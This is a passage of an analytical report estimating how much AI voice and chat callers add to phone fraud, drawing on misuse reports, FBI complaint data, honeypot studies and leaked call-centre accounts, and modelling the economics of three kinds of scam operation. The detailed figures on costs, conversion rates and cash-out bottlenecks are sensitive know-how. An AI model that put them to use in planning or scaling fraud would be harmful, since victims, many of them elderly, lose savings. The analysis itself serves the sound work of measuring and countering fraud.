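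*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the most recent comparison on sales, tested Javo, a text-chat sales agent that the author's company sells, on websites that also had human sales staff. Among visitors who engaged with the chat, 11.26% bought something from the AI and 11.20% from the staff. The AI's conversations cost 1.8% as much as the staff's. In a separate randomised trial on 100 websites, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of a leading general-purpose model with the same interface and tools. Scam experiments that use general-purpose models may therefore underestimate what a specialised one could do.

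These shoppers had chosen to visit a website to look at products, and they typed instead of talking. The trial was also designed to rule out only shortfalls of more than 7%, so it could miss a smaller one that would still be too large for an operation that can afford to lose only 3% of its takings. If the result carried over to telephone fraud, the persuasion effect relative to ordinary sales staff would be close to zero, and nearly all of the uplift would come from lower costs.

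## Evidence of AI callers in live fraud

Discussions of AI callers outside the laboratory often conflate three claims: that fraudsters use AI, that AI conducts their calls, and that AI increases what victims lose. A scam network's use of a chatbot to translate messages supports only the first claim. The second requires evidence such as recordings of fraudulent calls in which software did the talking. The third requires a comparison with what victims would have lost without AI. Public evidence for the first claim is strong, but there is little for the second and almost none for the third.

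### Fraudsters use AI, mostly to help human staff

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 romance-baiting insiders about AI, and all of them said that staff used it every day, mainly for translation and drafting. The researchers call a practice "routine" if at least 75% of these insiders described it and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did. Language tools were routine, and so was face-swapping software used to make a worker resemble the person in a profile during short video calls. Trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once were emerging, and no insider reported that AI ran the whole fraud.

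The researchers found the 34 interviewees through charities and personal contacts, and several may have worked in the same compound. If they had come from 34 randomly chosen operations, the absence of full automation would suggest that fewer than about 8% of operations had achieved it. The interviews would also miss an operation that had automated its junior jobs, because it would have no junior workers to interview. They were about text conversations and ended before the voice models of 2026 came out.

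More recent evidence points the same way. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated software from South East Asian compounds. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that the software translates messages, suggests replies suited to a particular victim and sets workers a daily number of people to contact. One program includes voice cloning. Huber emphasised that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the fraud.

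AI companies see some of this use directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages and forge documents. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts and police. They also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which suggests the network still depended on many people.

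OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar uses by networks that were probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups OpenAI banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at the company, called the change "evolution, not revolution" (WPTV, *Evolution, not revolution*).

These reports are good evidence that fraudsters use AI, but they can't show how common any particular use is. A company sees only what people do with its own models. WPTV mentions one group that used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that would run on DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. A fraudster who ran an AI caller on a downloaded model would not appear in any company's records. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its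 cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

Anthropic also tries to measure uplift in its report, but a company can observe only the harm done with AI, not what would have happened without it. In the Poipet case, OpenAI did not even know how much harm the network did. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they might have contacted hundreds of people, but it could not verify the scammers' references to victims who lost thousands of dollars.

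### Does AI conduct the calls?

AI does hold some deceptive text conversations by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI considered unusual. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot among its cases. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political influence operation in which a model imitated a real activist and chatted with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a model.

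Public evidence about phone calls is weaker, and much of it concerns cloned voices. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) warns that scammers call company employees and use cloned voices to imitate people the employees trust. But a human fraudster can speak through voice-changing software or play a short clip, so a cloned voice doesn't show that a language model generated the words.

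Telecompetitor reports that nearly a third of people in Hiya's six-country survey said they had received a scam call in the past year that used AI to mimic a voice they trusted. This figure is hard to interpret because participants in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues mistook more than half of the human voices for AI. Those participants knew to look for AI, so people answering ordinary calls are presumably less suspicious. Still, many of the reported AI calls could have come from humans, and people probably failed to notice some actual AI calls.

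Security vendors make stronger claims. One of them, Human Security, bought and took apart a "phone farm", a set of phones that lets one person operate many accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, quotes Human Security's conclusion that a bot can sustain hundreds of romance scam conversations at a time, replacing compounds full of coerced workers. The purchase shows that fraudsters can buy such tools, but not how many have done so or how much money a bot has obtained without human help.

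Honeypots could provide more direct evidence. Gan and colleagues (August 2026) studied 10,211 calls to a honeypot over 54 days. The callers reused a small set of scripts. The honeypot received 6.6 times as many calls on an average weekday as on an average weekend day, which implies roughly 250 calls per weekday and fewer than 40 per weekend day.

Either human or automated callers could produce this weekday pattern. People usually have a working week, while software can also call on Sundays. But an automated caller that claims to be from a bank or tax office is more believable when those offices are open, and if the software passes promising victims to a human, the human has to be at work. Some of the unwanted calls may also be ordinary telemarketing, which tends to follow business hours.

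The weekday pattern is therefore fairly weak evidence of human staff. Suppose 90% of human-staffed operations and 60% of automated ones keep office hours. If an operation was equally likely to be either before the pattern was seen, the pattern lowers the chance that it is automated from 50% to 40%. If only 10% of automated operations kept office hours, the chance would fall to 10%, but nobody knows whether the true share is closer to 60% or 10%.

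The recycled scripts are even weaker evidence of AI callers, because human callers use scripts too. Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, studied transcripts of 341 calls, totalling 90 hours, in which YouTubers pretended to fall for a scam. The scammers were almost certainly people, given the date. Each common type of scam went through a consistent series of stages, and the researchers' software could identify the type from a single utterance 80% to 90% of the time.

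A language model might make scripts harder to spot by varying the wording. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit and found that more than 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. The researchers could not tell whether people or models had written the messages.

Some other patterns would be more informative than office hours:

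- If calls drop on a public holiday in the country where the callers are thought to work, but not on holidays where the phones ring, the callers are probably people.
- If the same voice holds two different conversations at once, software is probably producing at least one of them, although two people could share a cloned voice.
- If a caller takes two or three seconds to answer every question, as the freight-negotiation agents did, that suggests AI, but faster models will make this test less useful.

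These tests require a honeypot that answers and keeps the caller talking. They may also need many more calls than 10,211, since a holiday lasts only a day or two. Larger collections are feasible. *Robocalls* describes an earlier honeypot in which up to 66,606 lines received about 1.5 million calls in 11 months.

Even a very large honeypot would miss some of the most lucrative fraud. The investment fraud groups in the Scam Empire files phoned people who had responded to adverts, but honeypots use unused phone numbers, which nobody has given out in response to an advert. If such a group switched to AI callers, honeypots would probably not detect it.

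### Official losses and complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It counts technical support fraud and government impersonation as call-centre fraud, although not all of these frauds begin with a phone call. The table combines the two categories.

| Call-centre fraud reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
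|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 51,750 | 53,369 | 80,218 |
| Losses | $1.32 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.93 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $25,500 | $35,000 | $36,600 |

Losses more than doubled in two years. In 2024 the average loss rose by 38%, while the number of complaints barely changed. In 2025 complaints rose by 50% and the average loss by only 4%. The 2025 pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI callers allowed fraudsters to reach more people.

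More reporting by victims could also explain this. Complaints about identity theft rose by 48% in 2025 and complaints about credit card and cheque fraud by 46%, and AI callers are unlikely to explain most of that rise. But complaints about phishing fell slightly, so people did not report more of every type of fraud.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI had not published such a total before, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

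| | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that kind | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Call-centre fraud | 834 | 1.0% | $27 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. Call-centre fraud accounts for only 3%, and the FBI separately reports a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. The breakdown by type of crime leaves out about 8,900 of these complaints and $95 million of the losses. Even if all $95 million were lost to call-centre fraud, complaints that mention AI would account for only about 4% of all call-centre fraud losses.

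Losses to call-centre fraud rose by $1.06 billion in 2025, about 40 times the $27 million in losses reported in complaints that mention AI. AI could therefore explain the whole increase only if victims failed to notice or mention it in nearly every case.

Many victims do not recognise the fraud itself. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. People who can't recognise a scam will often fail to recognise a synthetic voice. Complaints can also wrongly suggest that AI was used. Some victims may blame AI for a human's work, and a complaint might mention AI only because a fake fund claimed to use it for trading.

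Let a be the true share of frauds that involve AI, h the chance that a victim of one of those mentions AI, and f the chance that any other victim does. Then:

share of complaints that mention AI = a × h + (1 − a) × f

For call-centre fraud this share is about 1%. The table shows how little that reveals about a.

| Chance that a victim of AI fraud mentions AI (h) | Chance that another victim mentions it (f) | True share involving AI (a) |
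|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 5% | 1% | 0% |

The FBI reports that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment fraud losses, and takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. It may be right about the victims, but the gap isn't evidence of that, because the figures would look the same if most investment frauds involved no AI.

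Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure uplift, because human callers might have obtained some of the same money.

### Rising losses do not show that AI caused them

Winters (2026) told a US Senate committee that scam losses have "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which Winters dates to the end of 2023. In the Reddit data, scams that ask the recipient to reply also rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* mentions the timing but makes no claim about how much of the rise AI explains. That caution seems right, because fraud was already growing and trends differ between countries.

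In Australia, losses to phone scams rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2022, according to figures that Wood and colleagues cite. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can hardly explain the increase. South Korea's losses to voice phishing reached a five-year high in 2024. UK losses to people posing as banks or the police fell in 2025 to their lowest level since at least 2020, while the FBI's figure for government impersonation in the US almost doubled.

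Differences in banks' checks, police action and the choices of a few large syndicates are a more likely explanation than AI for why impersonation fraud rose in the US and fell in the UK. The timing argument, applied to both countries, would imply that AI increased this fraud in the US and reduced it in the UK. AI may still have had an effect in both countries, and UK losses might have fallen further without it. The figures cover different years and kinds of fraud, so they cannot settle the question.

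*AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) reports Interpol's conclusion that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. This comparison between fraudsters who use AI and those who don't may not isolate the uplift from AI, because the operations that buy AI tools probably differ from the rest in other ways. They may have more money, better leads or more reliable ways to move victims' payments.

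Suppose 100 large operations each make $1 million a month and 100 small ones each make $100,000. Ninety of the large ones and 10 of the small ones buy AI tools, which make no difference to anyone's profit. Operations with AI then average $910,000 a month and those without it average $190,000, so those with AI are 4.8 times as profitable even though the uplift is zero.

The FBI's figures on victims' losses also show little sign of such a large difference. In call-centre fraud, the average loss was about $31,800 in complaints that mention AI and $36,600 in the rest. In investment fraud, the averages were about $145,000 and $117,000 respectively. Profit could differ more than losses if AI reduces costs, but the savings estimated earlier are far too small to make a typical call centre several times as profitable.

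### What has happened in lawful call centres

Lawful call centres are a useful comparison because, like fraud operations, they pay people to talk on the phone, and researchers can count their staff. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, where replacing a worker saves the most.

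This figure understates the change if employment would otherwise have kept growing. Assuming growth of 2% a year, employment is now about 10% lower than it would have been. AI may not be responsible for all of that difference, and some of the software involved answers text messages instead of phone calls. But even by the larger figure, most call centre jobs seem to have survived nearly three years of improving AI.

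Fraud operations could adopt AI callers more quickly than lawful companies do. They have no regulators to satisfy and no reputation to protect, and an operation that dials numbers at random can tolerate errors that a bank could not. But they could also be slower, because many pay lower wages than US companies, risk losing their accounts with AI providers and cannot openly hire a company to install the system. The lawful industry's experience makes a sudden, complete replacement of human scammers seem unlikely, but it is weak evidence about whether a new kind of fraudster is starting out with AI alone.

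### Designs that could identify cause

AI companies do not make every language equally fluent at the same time, and researchers could use this. They would compare the change in phone fraud losses where a voice model has become fluent with the change where it has not:

estimated effect = change with a fluent model − change without one

Suppose voice models become convincing in Danish a year before they do in Finnish, and losses to phone fraud that year rise by 30% in Denmark and 18% in Finland. The estimated effect is then 12 percentage points, assuming losses would otherwise have grown equally fast in both countries. Researchers could check that assumption by comparing how fast phone fraud losses grew in earlier years, and how fast losses to email fraud grew, which a better voice model should not affect.

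Fraudsters who move their calls between countries would distort the result. If losses would have risen by 24% in both countries, but syndicates moved some calls from Finland to Denmark, the estimate could be 12 points even though the move didn't change the countries' combined losses. Google's newest live translation model covers more than 70 languages at once, which leaves few differences in release dates to study. Tests of a model's fluency in each language would probably be more useful than the dates. Because live translation also helps human callers, this design would measure the effect of voice AI in general, not just of AI callers.

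A sudden price cut would be another way to test whether cost holds AI callers back. It should matter most to operations whose human callers cost slightly less than AI. On the earlier figures, a fall from $4.80 to $2 an hour would make AI cheaper than many callers on fixed wages, but not cheaper than Indian callers who work on a small commission. If cost is the obstacle, honeypots should detect more AI callers from the fixed-wage operations after the cut, but little change from the commission-based ones. The effect of price would be hard to isolate if a better model were released at the same time. The price also wouldn't matter to fraudsters who use stolen access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who ran a model for about three weeks on a key stolen from another customer.

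Police raids remove human callers abruptly, so how quickly calls resume afterward could indicate how much an operation depends on those callers. Calls made by people should stop until the operation has hired or moved staff, while calls made by AI on servers elsewhere might continue through the raid. The FBI reports 13 joint operations with Indian police in 2025, which led to about 175 arrests, so there are enough raids to study.

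Most raids are too small to show up in national statistics. A raid in Noida in December 2025 closed a network that the FBI links to more than 600 US victims and $48.7 million in losses. Even if every victim reported in the same year, they would account for less than 1% of that year's call-centre complaints and under 2% of the losses. To measure a raid's effect, researchers would therefore have to recognise the network's calls in a honeypot before and after the raid, for example by their scripts. A quick recovery would not prove that AI was responsible, because human teams can also restart quickly, as the staff in Tbilisi did within a month. A slow recovery would be more informative because it would show that the network could not readily replace its people with software.

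AI companies could run a similar test when they ban a scam network. OpenAI's investigation in Poipet began with a lead from WhatsApp, which could presumably see how many messages the network's accounts sent before and after the ban. If OpenAI immediately banned a random half of the accounts it had identified and banned the rest two weeks later, the difference in messages or reported victims between the two groups would measure what access to ChatGPT added. This would underestimate what AI as a whole adds, because some scammers would switch to another model within days. Knowingly leaving some scammers with access for two more weeks is also an ethical problem. A more acceptable version would use delays that happen anyway, such as the time investigators need to confirm each account.

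## Estimating uplift for three kinds of operation

Nobody has measured how much AI callers add to a real fraud operation's takings. The leaked accounts, police data and experiments still allow a rough estimate, as long as it is clear which numbers are guesses. In the tables, "measured" inputs come from records of real frauds, "inferred" inputs combine evidence with a stated assumption, and "assumed" inputs have little or no supporting evidence.

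The low case combines the input values least favourable to the fraudsters, and the high case the most favourable. Real results probably fall between the two, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The profit figures exclude rent, managers' pay and other fixed costs, so the percentage change in an operation's final profit would be somewhat larger.

### An investment call centre fed by adverts

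Victims of the two groups in the Scam Empire leak lost an average of about $8,600 each, based on Qurium's totals of $275 million and 32,000 people. The Georgian group, the only one with a large archive of recorded calls, took less per victim and about $35 per recording.

The recordings average about 72 seconds. Voice services charge 8 to 25 cents a minute, so an automated call of that length costs 10 to 30 cents, less than a hundredth of the takings. If nine-tenths of the audio is missing, the average call lasted 12 minutes and would cost $1 to $3 to automate, still less than a tenth of the takings.

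This comparison overstates the value of an AI caller that only recruits new victims. First deposits of $250 come to about $1.50 per recorded call, and the retention desk brings in the rest of the money. The estimate therefore assumes that AI callers replace people on the conversion desk but not on the retention desk.

| Input | Human callers | AI, low | AI, central | AI, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
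| Leads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,300 | Assumed |
| Share who make a first deposit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 7% measured, 5% inferred, 9% assumed |
| Takings per depositor | $8,600 | $8,600 | $8,600 | $8,600 | Measured |
| Cost of conversion calls per lead | $27 | $17 | $7 | $4 | $27 inferred from reported pay, rest assumed |
| Marketer's fee per depositor | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Measured |
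| Cash-out, share of takings | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | Measured |
| Retention pay, share of takings | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Assumed |

The 5% comes from the Chinese debt-collection study, in which an older AI got about a third fewer promises to pay than human callers did. The 13% for cash-out is near the middle of the range Stocks and colleagues found.

With human callers, 1,000 leads produce 70 depositors, $602,000 in takings and about $367,000 in profit. The next table shows the results of changing one effect at a time, then all three together.

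| Change | Losses, low | Losses, central | Losses, high | Profit, low | Profit, central | Profit, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | −29% | 0 | +29% | −31% | 0 | +31% |
| Scale only | 0 | +10% | +30% | 0 | +10% | +30% |
| Cost only | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3% | +5% | +6% |
| Together | −29% | +10% | +67% | −28% | +16% | +78% |

The 29% gain from persuasion depends on whether the rest of the operation can collect the extra money. If conversion rises from 7% to 9%, the same leads produce 90 depositors and takings reach $774,000. To collect the additional $172,000 at the leaked target of $60,000 a month per retention agent, the group would need about three more agents, as well as payment channels that could move the money.

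If the retention desk has no time for the 20 extra depositors, they pay only $250 each and takings rise by $5,000, or less than 1%. The group would still owe its marketers about $20,000 for these depositors, because the fee per depositor does not fall when callers convert more leads. Better callers could therefore reduce profit until the group bought fewer leads.

The low case probably wouldn't last, because a group that tracks its agents on a leaderboard would notice the fall in deposits and go back to human callers. Its uplift would then be zero, apart from the losses during the trial.

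AI callers could do more if they also replaced retention agents. The Dublin diplomat talked with his callers for roughly 25 hours. Automating that much conversation would cost $120 to $375, or about 1% of what he lost. If automation cost $250 per depositor and saved the 10% of takings that the group spends on retention pay, the group would gain as long as takings fell by less than about 8%. Nobody has tested whether an AI can keep someone paying for months.

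Applying these percentages to a whole country adds another large uncertainty. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* estimates that Georgian centres may have stolen between $350 million and well over $1 billion from European, British and Canadian victims. A 10% increase would therefore be worth between $35 million and more than $100 million over the same period.

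### A cold-calling impersonation operation

The best data on cold calls come from iSpoof, a website that let fraudsters display a bank's phone number when they called. Police shut it down in 2022. Action Fraud's *More than 100 arrests in UK's biggest ever fraud operation* reports that users made about 3.5 million calls in the UK in the 12 months to August 2022. Of these, 350,000 calls to 200,000 people lasted more than a minute.

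Victims reported losing about £48 million, an average of £10,000 each, which implies about 4,800 victims. The loss was about £14 per call, or £240 for each person who stayed on the line for more than a minute. About 2.4% of those people reported a loss. The £48 million includes losses from text messages and may cover more than 12 months, so the true loss per call could be lower. It could also be higher, because many victims don't report fraud.

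Two comparisons suggest that these figures are roughly right. Finextra's *Cops shut down international spoofing ring behind million of pounds in fraud* reports estimated losses of more than £100 million worldwide, or about £10 for each of iSpoof's 10 million calls. ROCU, the UK's network of regional organised crime units, describes a small group of iSpoof users who called more than 1,000 people between 2021 and 2023 and took up to £277,000, or at most £277 per person called.

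A similar service, Russian Coms, shows how easily call length can lead to overestimates of success. The Record's *Suspects in 'Russian Coms' spoofing service arrested in London* says that about 170,000 of the service's 1.3 million calls lasted over five minutes, "indicating a successful fraud". Computer Weekly reports an average reported loss of over £9,400. At that average, if every long call had succeeded, victims would have lost about £1.6 billion in roughly three years, which is nearly as much per year as the UK's total losses to authorised fraud in 2025. Police initially identified 5,000 victims, about 3% of the number of long calls.

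The estimate starts with 1,000 people who talk to a human caller for more than a minute.

| Input | Human callers | AI, low | AI, central | AI, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People spoken to | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | Assumed |
| Share of the first 1,000 who pay | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% inferred, rest assumed |
| Loss per victim | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | Measured |
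| Cost of calling per person | £20 | £15 | £5 | £2 | Assumed |
| Contact details and phone services per person | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 | Assumed |
| Cash-out, share of takings | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Assumed |

People beyond the first 1,000 are half as likely to pay, because the callers presumably start with the most promising names. In the central case, AI callers persuade 10% fewer people than human callers do. This gap is smaller than in the debt-collection study because voice models have improved since then.

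| Change | Losses, low | Losses, central | Losses, high | Profit, low | Profit, central | Profit, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | −30% | −10% | +10% | −36% | −12% | +12% |
| Scale only | 0 | +25% | +100% | 0 | +20% | +81% |
| Cost only | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3% | +9% | +11% |
| Together | −30% | +12.5% | +120% | −32% | +19% | +139% |

In the central case, the AI is less convincing than the people it replaces but talks to 50% more people, so victims lose more in total. This holds only if the operation was short of callers and has enough bank accounts to receive 12.5% more money.

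An operation can also do better than these figures by replacing only its weaker callers. The group that ROCU describes employed several women to make calls, and the evidence suggested that one of them was the most successful. An organiser in that position could keep her and replace the others with AI.

Recent Russian data indicate that the number of calls may be a poor basis for estimating losses. GI-TOC cites an estimate from the bank Sberbank that scam calls in Russia fell from 8–10 million a day in 2024 to 5–6 million in 2025, while the amount stolen continued to rise. These figures are hard to verify, but they suggest that fraudsters chose their targets better, persuaded more of them or took more from each victim.

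### Family emergencies with a cloned voice

US prosecutors charged 13 people over a call centre in the Dominican Republic that allegedly used family emergency calls to defraud more than 400 Americans, whose average age was 84. The victims lost over $5 million, or about $12,500 each, according to *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts).

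The alleged division of labour resembles that of an investment call centre. An "opener" posed as the grandchild and a "closer" posed as the grandchild's lawyer. "Runners" in the US arranged to collect the cash, often by sending a taxi driver who knew nothing about the fraud. The callers often phoned victims again for more money. AI callers could replace the openers and closers, but not the runners.

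European losses per victim are similar or larger. Austria's interior ministry (BMI) recorded about 700 such calls in 2025, with losses of around €10 million, or €14,000 per case. The calls often lasted several hours, because the fraudsters try to stop the victim from hanging up and asking someone for advice.

Figures on how often the calls fail are much harder to find. Hamburg police recorded 510 calls in 2024, of which 29 succeeded, according to figures published by AfD-Fraktion Hamburg (2025), a party group in the city's parliament. The losses were about €860,000. In one week of July 2025, police in Middle Franconia, a district of Bavaria, recorded 93 attempts at call-centre fraud of all kinds, of which six succeeded (Kriminalpolizeiinspektion Erlangen's *Lage Callcenterbetrug* (2025)).

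Both sources suggest a success rate of about 6%, but most people who hang up on a fraudster presumably never tell the police. If people in Hamburg reported one failed call in ten, the true rate was 0.6%. At $12,500 per victim, an answered call would then bring in $75.

| Input | Human callers | AI, low | AI, central | AI, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered calls | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | Assumed |
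| Share who pay | 0.6% | 0.48% | 0.675% | 0.9% | 0.6% and 0.9% inferred, rest assumed |
| Loss per victim | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 | Measured |
| Cost of calling and cloning per call | $2 | $5 | $1 | $0.50 | Assumed |
| Contact details per call | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | Assumed |
| Couriers and laundering, share of takings | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Assumed |
| Extra money couriers can collect | | 0 | 20% | No limit | Assumed |

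The high figure of 0.9% is 1.5 times the human rate. The 1.5 is the ratio between the results for the cloned-sister call (36.1%) and the human-voiced grandmother call (24.1%) in the largest experiment, although the two calls used different stories. The central figure comes from assuming that cloning raises the success rate by 25% and that using an AI caller instead of a person lowers it by 10%.

| Change | Losses, low | Losses, central | Losses, high | Profit, low | Profit, central | Profit, high |
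|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | −20% | +12.5% | +50% | −21% | +13% | +53% |
| Scale only | 0 | +20% | +50% | 0 | +20% | +50% |
| Cost only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6% | +2% | +3% |
| Together | −20% | +20% | +125% | −27% | +23% | +134% |

Cost can reduce the uplift here because someone has to match each person with a recording of a relative, which a generic call doesn't require.

These results compare a cloned voice and an AI caller with human callers who have neither, but human callers can also use voice-cloning software. If the baseline includes cloning, the AI caller's persuasion effect in the central case falls from plus 12.5% to minus 10%. Its uplift in losses would be zero, because human callers with cloned voices would already persuade more people than the couriers could collect from. Most of the extra harm in this example comes from cloning and would occur without AI callers.

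### Why the three effects cannot be added

In the high case for the impersonation operation, the separate gains in profit are 12%, 81% and 11%, which add up to 104%. The combined gain is 139%. Each additional person is also more likely to pay and cheaper to call, so the effects multiply. If persuasion raises takings by a share a and scale raises them by a share b, then:

combined rise in takings = (1 + a) × (1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

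In the central family emergency case, by contrast, the combined gain in profit is only 23%, less than the sum of the separate gains, which is about 35%. Persuasion and scale would together raise takings by 35%, but the couriers can collect only 20% more.

A combined gain also cannot be divided uniquely between the effects, because each effect's share depends on the order in which they are counted. In the high impersonation case, AI saves £18 per person. This saving is worth £18,000 if counted before the operation expands from 1,000 people to 3,000, and £54,000 if counted afterwards.

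Sometimes neither calling more people nor lowering costs is worth anything without the other. Suppose each person in a further group would bring in £25 after cash-out, and calling each one, including contact details, costs £30 with a human caller and £15 with AI. Calling them at the old cost would lose £5 per person, and lowering the cost without calling them would bring in nothing from this group. An operation that did both would make £10 per person.

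### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much profit changes, in percentage points, when each effect goes from its low to its high value and everything else stays as it was with human callers. The last column instead shows how much of the high-case gain disappears if the operation can't collect more money than before and so makes only as many calls as it needs.

| Operation | Persuasion | Scale | Cost | Room to grow at other stages |
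|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 61 | 30 | 4 | 72 |
| Impersonation | 47 | 81 | 8 | 127 |
| Family emergency | 74 | 50 | 9 | 130 |

In all three operations, the capacity of the other stages matters most. If those stages cannot expand, the high-case gains in profit shrink to 6%, 12% and 4%, and victims lose no more than before.

Cost matters least because each conversation brings in so much money. The view that cheap automation is the main danger better fits fraud that earns little per call. In the earlier economic model, an average call brought in about 53 cents, so a few cents a minute decided whether it was profitable. Here an investment lead brings in about $600. Cost could matter more in the family emergency estimate if the assumed success rate is too high. If people report only one failed call in 100, an answered call brings in about $7.50, and saving $1 on it raises profit by 44%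 instead of 2%.

Researchers could narrow the investment estimate with the files they already have. If the retention desk was full, people who made their first deposit in a busy month should have paid less afterwards than people who made theirs in a quiet month. If they paid the same, the desk could probably have handled more depositors. Researchers would need to check that marketers were not supplying poorer leads in busy months. A trial at a lawful sales company could then test the conversion rate by randomly assigning leads to AI or human callers and tracking the customers' purchases for at least six months.

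For impersonation, the police could use the data from iSpoof's server, which held 70 million rows. Matching iSpoof accounts to reported losses would show whether users who called twice as many people took twice as much money. If their takings levelled off as they made more calls, bank records could show whether they ran out of promising targets or of bank accounts to receive payments. Russian experience suggests that a shortage of accounts may not last. GI-TOC reports that transactions through mule accounts there fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, after a new law, and that fraudsters switched to company accounts. Some also had victims buy gold and sell it at another bank.

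An inexpensive survey asking people whether they had received a family-emergency scam call, and whether they had reported it, would improve the estimate of the scam's success rate. Measuring persuasion would take an experiment with four groups: human and AI callers, each with and without a cloned voice. About 230 people per group would be enough to detect a difference in success rates as large as 24% versus 36%. Detecting that AI callers succeed 10% less often than human callers would take nearly 5,000 per group. Every participant would have to agree in advance to receive a simulated fraud call at some point.

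### New entrants without staff

All these estimates start with an operation that already exists. AI callers might also allow people to enter the trade who have no staff and don't want to make the calls themselves. A newcomer's baseline is zero, so everything it takes is uplift from its own point of view. For society, one has to subtract the money that other fraudsters would have taken from the same victims:

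added losses = number of newcomers × takings of each × (1 − share taken from rivals)

The iSpoof case shows that a cheap tool can attract many users. The service had 59,000 accounts in about two years, and worldwide losses of £100 million come to only about £1,700 per account. Some users probably had several accounts, and many may have stolen nothing.

Suppose AI callers attract 10,000 newcomers to fraud who take £1,700 each, and 30% of that money would otherwise have gone to other fraudsters. Victims then lose an additional £12 million, about the same as the central estimate for existing operations, a 12.5% rise on £100 million. Counting the newcomers therefore almost doubles the total increase, from 12.5% to 24%, although the money they take would not appear in any existing operation's accounts.

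Newcomers would still need contact details for victims and a way to collect the money. To collect it, they can hire the kind of payment services that the call centres in the leak used, several of which advertised to new customers on messaging apps. Newcomers mostly add to losses if these services can expand; otherwise, they mostly compete with established groups for the same accounts and push up the price.

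Higher cash-out fees could leave established groups worse off. If the fee rose from 13% to 20%, the investment call centre would lose about $42,000 for every 1,000 leads, roughly twice the $20,000 it saves by automating its conversion desk. Its profit would fall even though victims' total losses rose.
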